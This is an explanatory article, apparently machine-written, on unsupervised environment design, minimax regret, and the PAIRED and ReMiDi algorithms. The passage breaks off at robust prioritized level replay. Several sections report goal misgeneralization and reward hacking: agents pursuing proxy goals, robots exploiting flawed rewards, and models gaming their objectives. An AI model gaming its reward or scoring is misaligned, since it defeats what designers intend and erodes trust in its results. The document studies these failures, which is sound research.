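# Unsupervised Environment Design and Minimax Regret as Theories of Robustness Across Tasks

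## Policies, rewards and families of environments

Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a family of training methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical score. Ordinarily, a developer decides which situations the program practises in. In UED, the developer supplies a template with some details left open, such as a warehouse without the positions of the boxes, and an automatic procedure chooses those details during training based on how well the program is doing. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its name and its usual objective. Its procedure looks for the details that maximise the program's regret, which is the difference between the best achievable score and the program's own. Training on these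 cases aims at minimax regret, which means making the program's largest regret as small as possible.

Unsupervised environment design was originally meant to train agents that could cope with mazes and terrains they had never encountered. More recently, researchers have asked whether the same training also affects the goals an agent pursues, which makes the subject relevant to AI safety.

### A mouse in a maze

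*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) contains a small example that illustrates most of the vocabulary. A simulated mouse starts somewhere in a 13-by-13 grid, where some cells are walls and one open cell contains cheese. At each step, the mouse tries to move up, down, left or right. The episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or after 128 steps.

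The **policy** is the rule that picks the moves. It assigns a probability to each action in each situation. Here it is a neural network whose input is three stacked grids of zeros and ones, one marking the walls, one the mouse and one the cheese. The moves are more or less random at first, and training adjusts the network to make moves that tend to lead to reward more probable.

The **reward** is a number that the environment issues at every step. In this maze it is 1 on the step that collects the cheese and 0 on all others. The **return** adds up the rewards of an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

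$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and was 0.999 in these experiments. The cheese is the only reward, so a mouse that reaches it on step *d* earns a return of $\gamma^{d-1}$. This is about 0.981 for 20 steps and 0.906 for 100 steps, while a mouse that never arrives earns 0. Without the discount, 20 steps and 100 steps would both earn 1, and training would not favor the more direct route. Training is meant to increase the *expected* return, the average over many episodes, because chance may affect both the moves and the environment.

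An experimenter can calculate the best possible return in the maze from the length of the shortest path to the cheese, which a standard algorithm finds exactly, and can then measure how far any policy falls short. If walls seal off the cheese, the best possible return is 0 and all policies are equally good. In most environments of practical interest, however, nobody knows the best possible return.

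### Leaving the details open

One particular maze is a fully specified environment. The usual mathematical description of such an environment is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a set of observations *O*, a transition function $\mathcal{T}$ that gives the probability of each next state, an observation function $\mathcal{I}$ that determines what the agent sees, a reward function $\mathcal{R}$ and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent may see less than the whole state. The mouse sees its entire maze, but a robot does not see behind a shelf. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) explains that an agent with such a limited view often needs some memory of what it has seen and done.

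Dennis and colleagues added one ingredient, a set Θ of free parameters:

$$\mathcal{M} = \langle A, O, \Theta, S, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma \rangle, \qquad \mathcal{T}: S \times A \times \Theta \to \Delta(S)$$

Here Δ(*S*) is the set of probability distributions over states. The whole object is an **underspecified environment**. Choosing a value θ from Θ turns it into an ordinary POMDP, called a **level** after the video game term, and Θ is the **level space**. In the most general version, θ can change at every time step, as when random forces keep pushing a simulated robot. In the mazes, θ stays the same for the whole episode.

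For the mouse, a level consists of a wall layout, a starting cell and a cheese cell. There are 169 × 168 × 2<sup>167</sup> such levels, or about 5 × 10<sup>54</sup>. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained each mouse policy on 200 million steps of experience, so even if every step had come from a different maze, the policy would have encountered at most 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> of them. Its behavior in all the others depends on how it generalizes. A guarantee about "every level" covers only the levels in Θ. Results about these mazes don't apply to a maze with a cat in it unless the designer included cats in the level space.

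The parameters in Θ are mostly physical, such as the positions of obstacles, the agent and its target, or the forces acting on a body. The reward function usually stays the same across levels. Dennis and colleagues define the transition function as depending on θ and the reward as depending only on the state, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) also has one reward function for all levels. For example, moving the cheese in a maze changes where the agent gets its reward, but the reward for reaching the cheese is still 1.

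Sharing one reward function across levels is more a convention than a necessity. *COvolve* (2026) lets θ affect the reward function too, and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) gives each level its own reward function and dynamics. A level space could then contain quite different tasks.

Even then, each level has a single reward function, which is assumed to be correct. The mathematics includes no second function for what the designer actually wanted. To discuss mistakes in the scoring, we need both. The **true reward** expresses what the designer wants, and the **training reward** is the score the computer calculates during training. Most UED researchers treat the two as identical without comment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume a reliable reward signal for the intended goal, but concede that in practice reward functions may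 be wrong in rare corner cases. This matters because a procedure that searches for large regret tends to find such cases.

### Which levels to train on

A level space defines which levels are possible. Training also needs a distribution that sets how often each kind of level appears, and a poorly chosen distribution can ruin a policy even when the reward is sound.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with a video game called CoinRun, in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training. When the experimenters then put coins in random places, the agent mostly ignored them and ran competently to the right-hand end. Similarly, a simulated mouse trained in mazes with cheese always in the upper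 right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent far more likely to go for it.

Two percent is not always enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used mazes in which the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and ordinary training kept producing mice that went to the corner until roughly 10% of the levels had the cheese placed at random. The percentage needed can't be worked out from the reward function alone, because it depends on the environment and probably on which rule is easier for the network to learn.

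The standard way of handling the choice is **domain randomization**: fix a distribution over levels in advance, draw fresh levels from it throughout training, and maximize the average return. If Λ is the distribution and $V(\pi;\theta)$ the expected return of policy π on level θ, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\,[V(\pi;\theta)]$$

The name "domain randomization" comes from robotics. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, deliberately unrealistic textures. They reasoned that with enough variety in the simulated images, the real world might be just one more variation for the network. The detector located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them amid clutter.

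Average return barely penalizes failure in rare environments. Suppose one training maze in a thousand has its cheese away from the corner. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so a policy that plays perfectly when the cheese is in the corner and scores 0 otherwise loses at most 0.001 of average return. Training rarely gets that close to the optimum, so a mouse that ignores the cheese can be indistinguishable by average return from a fully trained one.

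Dennis and colleagues point out a related problem with domain randomization. Randomly placed blocks hardly ever form anything like a real maze, so an agent can do well on average and still fail in a real one. Domain randomization also does not adapt to what the agent has already mastered. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes it as the degenerate case of environment design, in which the component that chooses levels assigns them all the same value and therefore picks at random. UED proper lets the choice depend on the current policy.

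### A wrong reward and a wrong goal

The corner-seeking mouse had a correct reward function, which gave reward for reaching the cheese and none for reaching the corner. Its failure is an example of **goal misgeneralization**. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term by behaviour. In a new setting, the system still has the capabilities it would need for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal. That other goal, here "go to the corner", is a **proxy goal**. The definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal internally or have a desire.

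Goal misgeneralization differs from plain breakdown because the agent keeps its capabilities. In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert bot. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully, incurring repeated penalties. Only the second case is goal misgeneralization, and the agent scored much worse in it than if it had done nothing.

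The idea of a proxy goal is useful but slightly too simple. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained and found that it went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others.

In **reward hacking**, the training reward itself is wrong. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the example of a household robot with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen to clean. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the training reward counts only the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 point of training reward and 1 of true reward, while a robot that cleans only the other two rooms earns 0 and 2. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, and Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if this happens for at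 least one pair of policies. Increasing the training reward can then reduce the true reward. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning and conclude that today's large general-purpose models still game their objectives, sometimes more inventively than their predecessors.

The word "proxy" causes some confusion because it has two meanings. Skalse and colleagues use it for the flawed reward function, while in the work on misgeneralization it means the goal that a policy learns despite a sound reward function.

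An agent's behavior does not always show which of the two failures has occurred, or whether either has. In *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise on a small grid with pits, the experimenters changed the reward for falling into a pit. At +20, the agent headed for the nearest pit in all ten training runs, which was optimal under that reward. At +5, the agent also went for a pit, although the best policy under that reward does not, because it had not learned enough. The experimenters at first mistook this second case for reward hacking.

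The causes matter because the remedies differ. More varied levels can correct the mouse's behaviour, because its reward function is correct and running to the corner earns less reward once training includes enough mazes with the cheese elsewhere. More varied levels would not help the cleaning robot, because its reward function is wrong. As long as it is rewarded only for cleaning attics, it would keep learning to leave kitchens dirty, even if it practised in ten thousand different houses.

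Nobody knows how to write a reward function that stays safe to optimize on every task a capable agent might meet. UED raises the question of whether robustness over a family of levels could stand in for one. A level space can be enormous, and if θ can also set the task and its scoring, near-optimal play on every level might seem to amount to good conduct on every task. But "near-optimal" is defined by the training reward on each level, including any flaws in that reward. A policy could also learn a general habit of looking for weaknesses in whatever scores it, and carry that habit to tasks outside the level space.

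## Minimax regret as a rule for choosing a policy

In terms of expected return *V*, the **regret** of a policy π on a level θ is

$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

A mouse that takes 100 steps to reach cheese 20 steps away earns 0.906 when it could have earned 0.981, so its regret is about 0.075. A mouse that never reaches it has a regret of 0.981. Regret is zero for every mouse if walls seal off the cheese, because no mouse could have earned a reward.

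A policy has a separate regret on each level, and **minimax regret** picks a policy whose largest one is as small as possible:

$$\pi_{\text{MMR}} \in \arg\min_{\pi} \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)$$

Suppose the smallest achievable maximum regret is 0.2. The chosen policy then falls at most 0.2 short of the best possible return on every level in Θ. This holds however often each level occurs, because the formula contains no distribution over levels. The returns in the formula come from the training reward, so the bound applies to training regret. It is guaranteed to hold for true regret, which is computed from the true reward, only if the two rewards agree.

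### Decisions under ignorance

Decision theorists studied this kind of choice long before anyone trained neural networks. In a decision under ignorance, the chooser knows the possible states of the world and what each option would yield in each state, but has no probabilities for the states. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, made an early axiomatic study of rules for such decisions. In UED, the options are policies and the states are levels. Dennis and colleagues matched three of the classical rules to ways of choosing training levels:

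| Rule | Proposed by | Policy it selects | Matching choice of levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient reason | Pierre-Simon Laplace, 1774 | Highest average, with all states equally likely | Uniformly at random (domain randomization) |
| Maximin | Abraham Wald, 1950 | Highest score in its worst state | Where the current policy scores lowest |
| Minimax regret | Leonard Savage, 1951 | Smallest largest regret | Where the current policy has most regret |

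The three rules can lead to different choices even in a simple case. Suppose there are 100 levels and only two policies to choose from. Policy A performs perfectly on the easy levels but fails the hard ones, while policy B does fairly well on both.

| | 95 easy levels | 4 hard levels | 1 impossible level | Average | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.950 | 0 | 0.8 |
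| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.887 | 0 | 0.1 |

Policy A has the higher average score because hard levels are rare. Maximin ranks the two policies equally, since both score 0 on the impossible level. Minimax regret selects B, whose score is never more than 0.1 below A's on any level.

Maximin would also select B if the impossible level were absent. A single impossible level is enough to ruin the comparison, and an adversary that looks for low scores will find such levels. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, the adversary learned to put the goal out of reach. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe the same weakness in infrastructure planning. If costs are high in one disaster scenario whatever the planner does, minimizing the worst cost means choosing the plan that is best in that scenario, even if its advantage there is tiny and it does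 much worse everywhere else. Regret removes the part of the cost that no decision can change. Puppe and Schlag (2006) take a different approach, showing that if payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, ignoring those states is consistent with Milnor's axioms for maximin.

Following maximin can even mean ignoring useful evidence. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, discusses a bettor who watches *n* tosses of a possibly biased coin and then names a number *q* between 0 and 1. The bettor pays a fine of $(1-q)^2$ if the next toss is heads and $q^2$ if it is tails. Under maximin, the bettor names ½ whatever the earlier tosses were, because a fair coin is the worst case and ½ is the best answer to it. The regret on a coin with heads probability *p* is $(q-p)^2$, and a bettor who minimizes the largest expected regret does use the tosses. After 100 tosses, the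 worst expected regret is about 0.002, compared with 0.25 for always naming ½.

The result of equal weighting depends on how the chooser counts the states. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives an example with two options and two states. The first option pays 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, and the other pays 1 and 7. The first option has the higher average, 5 against 4, but if the chooser splits the second state into two identical copies, the averages become 4 and 5 and the preference reverses. The same problem arises in a space of levels. A decorative parameter that exists only in some mazes multiplies the number of those mazes and so gives them more weight under uniform sampling, but it does not change the largest regret.

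Minimax regret depends on the scale of the rewards. If the rewards on the easy levels in the table were ten times as large, B's regret on them would be 1.0, and the rule would select A. This is hardly a problem when levels differ only in the walls of a maze. But if θ also sets the task and its scoring, the designer has to decide how to weigh points on one task against points on another, and the guarantee depends on that decision.

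### When the rule guarantees success

Some tasks have a clear line between success and failure. For these, Dennis and colleagues proved that minimax regret finds a successful policy under three conditions:

1. Every achievable return is either a failure, between $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}$, or a success, between $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$, with $F_{\max} < S_{\min}$.
2. Each of these two bands is narrower than the gap between them, $C = S_{\min} - F_{\max}$.
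3. Some single policy π* succeeds on every level where success is possible.

Every minimax-regret policy then succeeds on every level where success is possible.

The proof first bounds the regret of π*. On a solvable level, π* earns at least $S_{\min}$ and no policy earns more than $S_{\max}$, so its regret is at most the width of the success band. On an unsolvable level, every policy's return lies in the failure band, so the regret of π* is at most the width of that band. Both widths are less than *C*, so the largest regret of π* is less than *C*. A minimax-regret policy's largest regret is no greater than that of π*, so it is also less than *C*. But a policy that fails on a solvable level earns at most $F_{\max}$ where at least $S_{\min}$ was possible, so its regret there is at least *C*. Therefore, no minimax-regret policy can fail on a solvable level.

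The result is useful when no policy can be optimal everywhere. A mouse that sees only nearby cells has to search for the cheese, so it can't take the shortest route in every maze and some regret is unavoidable. With a discount factor of 0.999 and a limit of 128 steps, reaching the cheese earns between about 0.881 and 1, and failing earns 0. Successful runs therefore differ by at most about 0.119, which is less than the 0.881 difference between the slowest success and failure. Because of this, if some policy always finds reachable cheese in time, every minimax-regret policy does too, though perhaps by a roundabout route. With a discount factor of 0.98, success could earn as little as 0.077. Successful runs could then differ by more than the slowest success differs from failure, and the proof would no longer work.

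When rewards for success vary widely, minimax regret can select a policy that fails on some levels. Suppose failure earns 0, success earns between 0.3 and 1, and there are two levels and two policies. The cautious policy earns 0.3 on both levels. The bold policy earns 1 on the first level but fails on the second, where the best possible reward is 0.3. The largest regret is 0.7 for the cautious policy and 0.3 for the bold one, so minimax regret selects the bold policy even though it fails on the second level.

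When scores for failure vary widely, minimax regret can also select a policy that never succeeds. Suppose success earns 0.5 and failure earns between −1 and 0. One policy succeeds on a solvable level but scores −1 on an unsolvable one, while the other fails on both and scores 0 each time. The first policy's largest regret is 1 and the second's is 0.5, so minimax regret selects the second.

The first condition also excludes policies that succeed only some of the time, because their expected returns can fall between the two bands. The third condition is the most demanding, because one policy must succeed on all solvable levels, including any that look identical to the agent but require opposite actions.

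Neither of the other rules has this property. Dennis and colleagues give an example for each, in which scores from 75 to 100 count as success and scores from −1 to 0 as failure. In the first example, one policy scores 0 on each of two levels, and another scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin selects the first policy because its worst score is higher. In the second example, one policy scores 75 on all five levels, and each of five others scores 0 on a different level and 100 on the other four. Under any distribution over the levels, the first policy averages 75 and at least one of the others averages 80 or more, so maximizing the average score never selects the policy that always succeeds.

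### Options that nobody chooses

Gustafsson proves that no rule for decisions under ignorance can satisfy five attractive conditions at once, and minimax regret violates two of them. One is expansion consistency, which requires that adding an option never changes the ranking of the existing options. The other is strong dominance, which requires preferring one option to another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some.

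*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) illustrates the failure of expansion consistency with a robot that falls down a flight of stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. The fall broke either one cupcake, which the customer will tolerate, or ten, which the customer won't. The robot can continue, go back for a fresh batch, or count the damage before deciding, which reduces its payoff by 4,999. A fourth option is a gamble with twice the gains and losses of continuing.

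| Option | Payoff if 1 broken | Payoff if 10 broken | Largest regret without the gamble | Largest regret with the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 14,999 |
| Gamble | 20,000 | −20,000 | not available | 20,000 |

Without the gamble, checking has the lowest maximum regret. The gamble raises the best possible payoff in the one-cupcake case from 10,000 to 20,000, which adds 10,000 to the regret of every other option in that case. Continuing had no regret there, so its maximum regret stays at 10,000, which is now lower than checking's. Adding the gamble therefore makes the robot switch from checking to continuing, even though it does not take the gamble.

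The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret on these grounds. Savage compared the behavior to that of a customer who buys duck instead of chicken on learning that the butcher also has goose. Savage conceded the point, but replied that nobody claims the rule finds the best option. He regarded it as a rule of thumb for cases where "best" is too hard to define. He also thought the behavior was natural for a group. A banquet committee about to order chicken might compromise on duck once somebody mentions goose. In the preface to the 1972 edition, he listed minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

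People may exploit this defect by adding options strategically. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly the cheapest in at least one scenario, somebody can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitably designed alternative. A firm bidding for a public contract could benefit from such a decoy. The concern is practical because Britain's electricity grid operator has used minimax regret to decide which network projects to start.

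Anderson and Zachary consider rules that rank options by any continuous, non-decreasing function of their regrets. If such a rule also ignores irrelevant alternatives, it is equivalent to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities. The main attraction of minimax regret is that it doesn't require probabilities, and keeping that advantage means accepting some dependence on the list of options.

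Later axiomatic work shows that this dependence is limited. Halpern and Leung describe a condition called independence of never strictly optimal alternatives, under which a new option can't change the ranking if, in every state, some existing option is at least as good. They credit Jörg Stoye with proving that this condition and a set of more familiar ones characterize minimax regret. The condition rules out the decoy effect, in which people find an option more attractive next to an inferior version of it. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that adding a dominated option never changes a minimax-regret choice.

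Minimax regret does not follow a single ranking of options. In *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player who minimizes regret is indifferent among three of her four actions. When one of the three becomes unavailable, she is no longer indifferent between the other two. A preference order can't represent both choices, so theorists use a function from sets of options to choices instead. In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, Stoye (2011) presents this as an advantage, treating a chooser's violations of independence as evidence that the chooser perceives ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds on his axioms to characterize a version of minimax regret for decisions made in stages.

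In UED, the options are the policies the agent could have. This set usually stays fixed during training, but it still matters because regret on each level is measured against the best policy in the set. Adding a policy can change which of the old ones has the lowest maximum regret, even if the agent never adopts the new one, but only if the new policy beats the existing best on some level. That might happen if the designer gives the agent a memory, an extra action, or access to a way of scoring that the designer had overlooked.

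### Levels that look alike

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) examines a problem that arises even with a fixed set of policies. In a T-maze, the agent stands at a junction with a hidden goal on one side. It earns +1 for turning the right way and −1 for turning the wrong way. The two versions of the maze look identical, so any policy must turn left with the same probability *p* in both. Its regret is $2(1-p)$ when the goal is on the left and $2p$ when it is on the right. The worst-case regret is lowest at *p* = ½, where both equal 1. Beukman and colleagues call this **irreducible regret** because no amount of training can lower it.

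Such regret comes from having to commit before knowing which environment one is in. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, study planners that can prepare several policies and pick one after learning which environment is real. Going from one policy to two gave the largest reduction in regret in all their benchmarks, and often brought it close to zero. They also prove that minimizing the maximum regret is NP-hard even for one policy, if that policy has no memory and does not randomize. It is therefore widely believed that no efficient method can find the minimax-regret policy in every such case.

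In Beukman and colleagues' example, the level space also contains ordinary mazes, in which reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0, so regret in them can't exceed 0.9. Once the agent turns left and right equally often in the T-mazes, an adversary that maximizes regret offers only T-mazes, half of each kind. The agent can't improve on these, and no other level would give the adversary more regret, so the two are in a Nash equilibrium. The agent may never learn to solve the ordinary mazes, although it could do so without losing anything in the T-mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this **regret stagnation**.

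An agent that walks into a wall in every ordinary maze satisfies minimax regret just as an agent that solves them all does, because its worst regret there is 0.9 and the bound is 1. The rule ranks the two equally, which violates strong dominance, as Gustafsson records. Beukman and colleagues note that chance and the network's starting weights typically determine which of the tied policies training produces.

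Even without a tie, the rule can sacrifice a lot for a small gain in the worst case. Savage gives the example of estimating a coin's bias from a large number of tosses, with squared error as the loss. The usual estimate is the observed proportion of heads. With 100,000 tosses, its worst expected loss is only about 0.6% higher than that of the minimax estimate, and it does better whenever the true bias is more than about 0.04 away from ½. At a bias of 0.7, its expected loss is about 15% lower. Most people would prefer the usual estimate unless they had strong reasons to think the coin was nearly fair.

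Anderson and Zachary show that if a plan consists of *n* continuous quantities and the costs have a suitable shape, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the minimax solution, however many are listed. They conclude that planners who use the rule to avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up relying on a similarly arbitrary choice of scenarios. A level space has the same weakness, as in the T-maze example, where two levels set the bound for all the others.

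*Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post, argues that minimax regret does not favor policies that transfer to new levels. It describes three training mazes in which an agent could either follow blue tiles to the goal or learn to recognize each maze and take the fastest route from memory. The memorizing policy has zero regret on all three mazes. Following blue tiles is slightly slower in one of them, so it is not a minimax-regret policy, but it is the only one of the two policies that works in a fourth maze. The argument is correct for a fixed set of training levels. If Θ includes the fourth maze, memorizing the first three no longer minimizes the largest regret over Θ, but the agent benefits only if training reaches that maze or enough others like it.

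### Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret

To break the ties, Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter rule, **Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret**. It keeps the solution of the original game and then plays further games over the levels that remain:

1. Find an equilibrium of the ordinary game, with a policy π<sub>1</sub> and an adversary Λ<sub>1</sub>.
2. List every history of observations and actions that could occur when π<sub>1</sub> plays the levels that Λ<sub>1</sub> offers. Freeze the policy's behavior on these histories.
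3. Remove those levels from the adversary's choices and find an equilibrium for the rest. The policy may change only on histories that are not frozen.
4. Repeat until the adversaries have between them offered every level.

In the T-maze example, the first round fixes the agent's even split between left and right at the junction. Ordinary mazes look different to the agent, so the first round does not fix its behavior in them, and it can learn to solve them in later rounds.

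Beukman and colleagues prove that after each round, the policy still minimizes the largest regret over all of Θ. The frozen histories include everything that can happen on the levels from earlier rounds, so regret on those levels stays the same. On the remaining levels, keeping the policy unchanged is always an option, so its largest regret there can't increase. They also prove that for every history that can arise under the final policy, its behavior is optimal given some belief about which level it is in, and that this belief follows Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. This result justifies the word "Bayesian."

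Requiring minimax regret after every history can destroy the overall guarantee. Beukman and colleagues show this with an example in which an agent must bet $100 on whether it is in level A or level B, after receiving a signal that is correct 99% of the time. Following the signal earns $98 on average in either level, and the most the agent could earn is $100, so the regret is $2. But level B is still possible after a signal for A, and applying minimax regret at that point takes no account of how improbable B has become. The agent therefore bets on each level half the time, earns nothing on average, and has a regret of $100. Freezing the earlier solution avoids this increase in regret.

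The refinement leaves some ties unbroken. A more thorough rule would compare tied policies by second-largest regret, then third-largest, and so on. Beukman and colleagues do this only for levels that the agent can distinguish from those already settled, and leave the full rule to future work. Nordbrock had already studied an iterated form of minimax regret in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (1974), and gave conditions under which it satisfies eight desirable properties that no commonly used criterion satisfies in general.

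### The ReMiDi experiments

Beukman and colleagues turned their procedure into an algorithm called ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions). The theoretical procedure needs a separate policy and adversary for each round and may need as many rounds as there are levels. ReMiDi instead trains one network for a fixed number of steps per round, with four rounds in the maze experiments. Each round has its own store of high-regret levels. From the second round on, the algorithm rejects a new level if everything the agent experiences there matches a level in an earlier store. If only part of the experience matches, it trains the network on the rest.

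The experiments compared ReMiDi with Robust PLR, a standard method that collects randomly generated levels with high regret and trains the agent on them. Both methods used exact regret wherever it could be calculated, so errors in estimating regret were not the main cause of the differences in their results.

When half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes, Robust PLR ended up training almost exclusively on T-mazes and did poorly on a standard set of ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi moved on to other levels after its first round and solved more of the test mazes. In another experiment, the adversary could blindfold the agent by replacing everything it saw with zeros. Robust PLR stagnated again, training almost entirely on blindfolded levels, but it still solved many of the ordinary test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi.

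The clearest result came from a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. In some levels the agent could see which lever was correct, and it earned +1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. In the rest, the answer was hidden and the rewards were +10 and −10. An agent can only guess in the hidden levels, so its average return there is about −9.7 and its regret about 19.7. Its regret in a visible level can't exceed 2, so an agent can satisfy minimax regret even if it always pulls a wrong lever there. Both methods guessed correctly about once in 64 tries in hidden levels. In visible levels, ReMiDi always pulled the correct lever, while Robust PLR had almost never trained on such levels and failed.

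A robotics experiment gave similar results. The adversary could either disturb a simulated robot's movements as it tried to walk or make it guess an arbitrary action for a reward of plus or minus 10,000. Robust PLR trained mainly on the guessing task. In walking tests without disturbances, a four-legged robot scored −50 after training with Robust PLR and 257 with ReMiDi, and a two-legged robot scored 126 and 344. ReMiDi also did better with the other two body types.

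Beukman and colleagues designed these environments to have high irreducible regret. They acknowledge that irreducible regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy can often do well on every level, and partly because most methods use rough estimates of regret that lessen its effect. They expect it to matter more as estimates improve and environments become more complex. ReMiDi also has to know whether a history could have occurred on an earlier level. Beukman and colleagues could compute this exactly in their deterministic simulations, but elsewhere the agent would probably need to learn it. The theorems also hold only at equilibrium, and nothing ensures that training reaches one.

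## How an adversarial curriculum searches for a minimax-regret policy

The mouse's level space contains far too many mazes to measure regret on all of them, so UED methods search for a minimax-regret policy through a game. An adversary picks levels on which the current policy has high regret, the policy trains on them, and the adversary then picks different levels in response to the improved policy. This sequence of training levels is called a curriculum.

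### The game and its equilibrium

In the idealized game, one player chooses a policy π and the adversary chooses a distribution Λ over levels. The adversary's payoff is the expected regret of π on levels drawn from Λ, and the policy player's payoff is the negative of that. Only the adversary needs to know the regret. The best achievable return on a level does not depend on π, so for a fixed Λ, the policy player can reduce expected regret by increasing expected return, as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

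The game is at a Nash equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A short argument shows that the policy π* in any such equilibrium is a minimax-regret policy:

1. Let *R* be the expected regret at the equilibrium. If π* had regret above *R* on some level, the adversary could gain by always offering that level. The regret of π* is therefore at most *R* everywhere.
2. Any other policy has an expected regret of at least *R* on the adversary's levels. Otherwise, the policy player could gain by switching to it.
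3. An average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, so the other policy has a regret of at least *R* on some level. Its largest regret is no smaller than that of π*.

Players who take turns improving do not necessarily reach an equilibrium. If the policy always turns left in the T-mazes, the adversary's best response is to put the goal on the right. The policy then learns to turn right, the adversary moves the goal to the left, and the two can keep cycling without settling on an even split between left and right.

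### PAIRED

The first algorithm for this game was PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020. The adversary needs to know the best achievable return, and PAIRED trains a second policy to stand in for it. The **protagonist** is the policy the designer wants, and the **antagonist** is the stand-in. Each round of training has four steps:

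1. The adversary, itself a neural network, builds a level. In the maze experiments, it places the agent, then the goal, then one obstacle at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's highest return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase the estimate, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

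The adversary gets no reward for impossible levels, because both agents get zero return there. It gets little reward for very hard levels too. When faster solutions earn higher returns, the antagonist's return is highest on easy levels, so the adversary does best with the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. Such levels get harder as the protagonist improves.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy at an equilibrium, provided that the antagonist and the adversary *jointly* play a best response to it. The joint condition matters because the antagonist and the adversary can otherwise get stuck where neither gains by changing alone, although they could gain by changing together. For example, if neither the protagonist nor the antagonist can open locked doors, both fail in mazes that require it. The adversary then gains nothing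 by building those mazes, so the antagonist never gets to practice. Without the joint condition, the proof shows only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level.

The main experiment used mazes in which the agents saw only the area in front of them. It compared PAIRED with domain randomization and with a maximin adversary, which tried only to lower the protagonist's return. The trained agents then attempted human-designed mazes that they had not seen in training, with ten trials for each of five training runs. In the two hardest, named Labyrinth and Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained against the maximin adversary succeeded in 10% and 0%, and those trained with domain randomization never succeeded in either.

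In a second experiment, the adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. After the experimenters removed an initial limit on these forces, the maximin adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible. These results were important in 2020, but simpler methods outperformed PAIRED within a year.

### Robust prioritized level replay

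Learning to build levels is difficult. The adversary in PAIRED makes dozens of placements before it gets a single reward, and it can't easily tell which of them mattered. Prioritized level replay (PLR) does without a trained builder. It generates levels at random and keeps the useful ones in a store called a buffer. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, turned this method into **robust PLR**, which starts every episode with a weighted coin flip:

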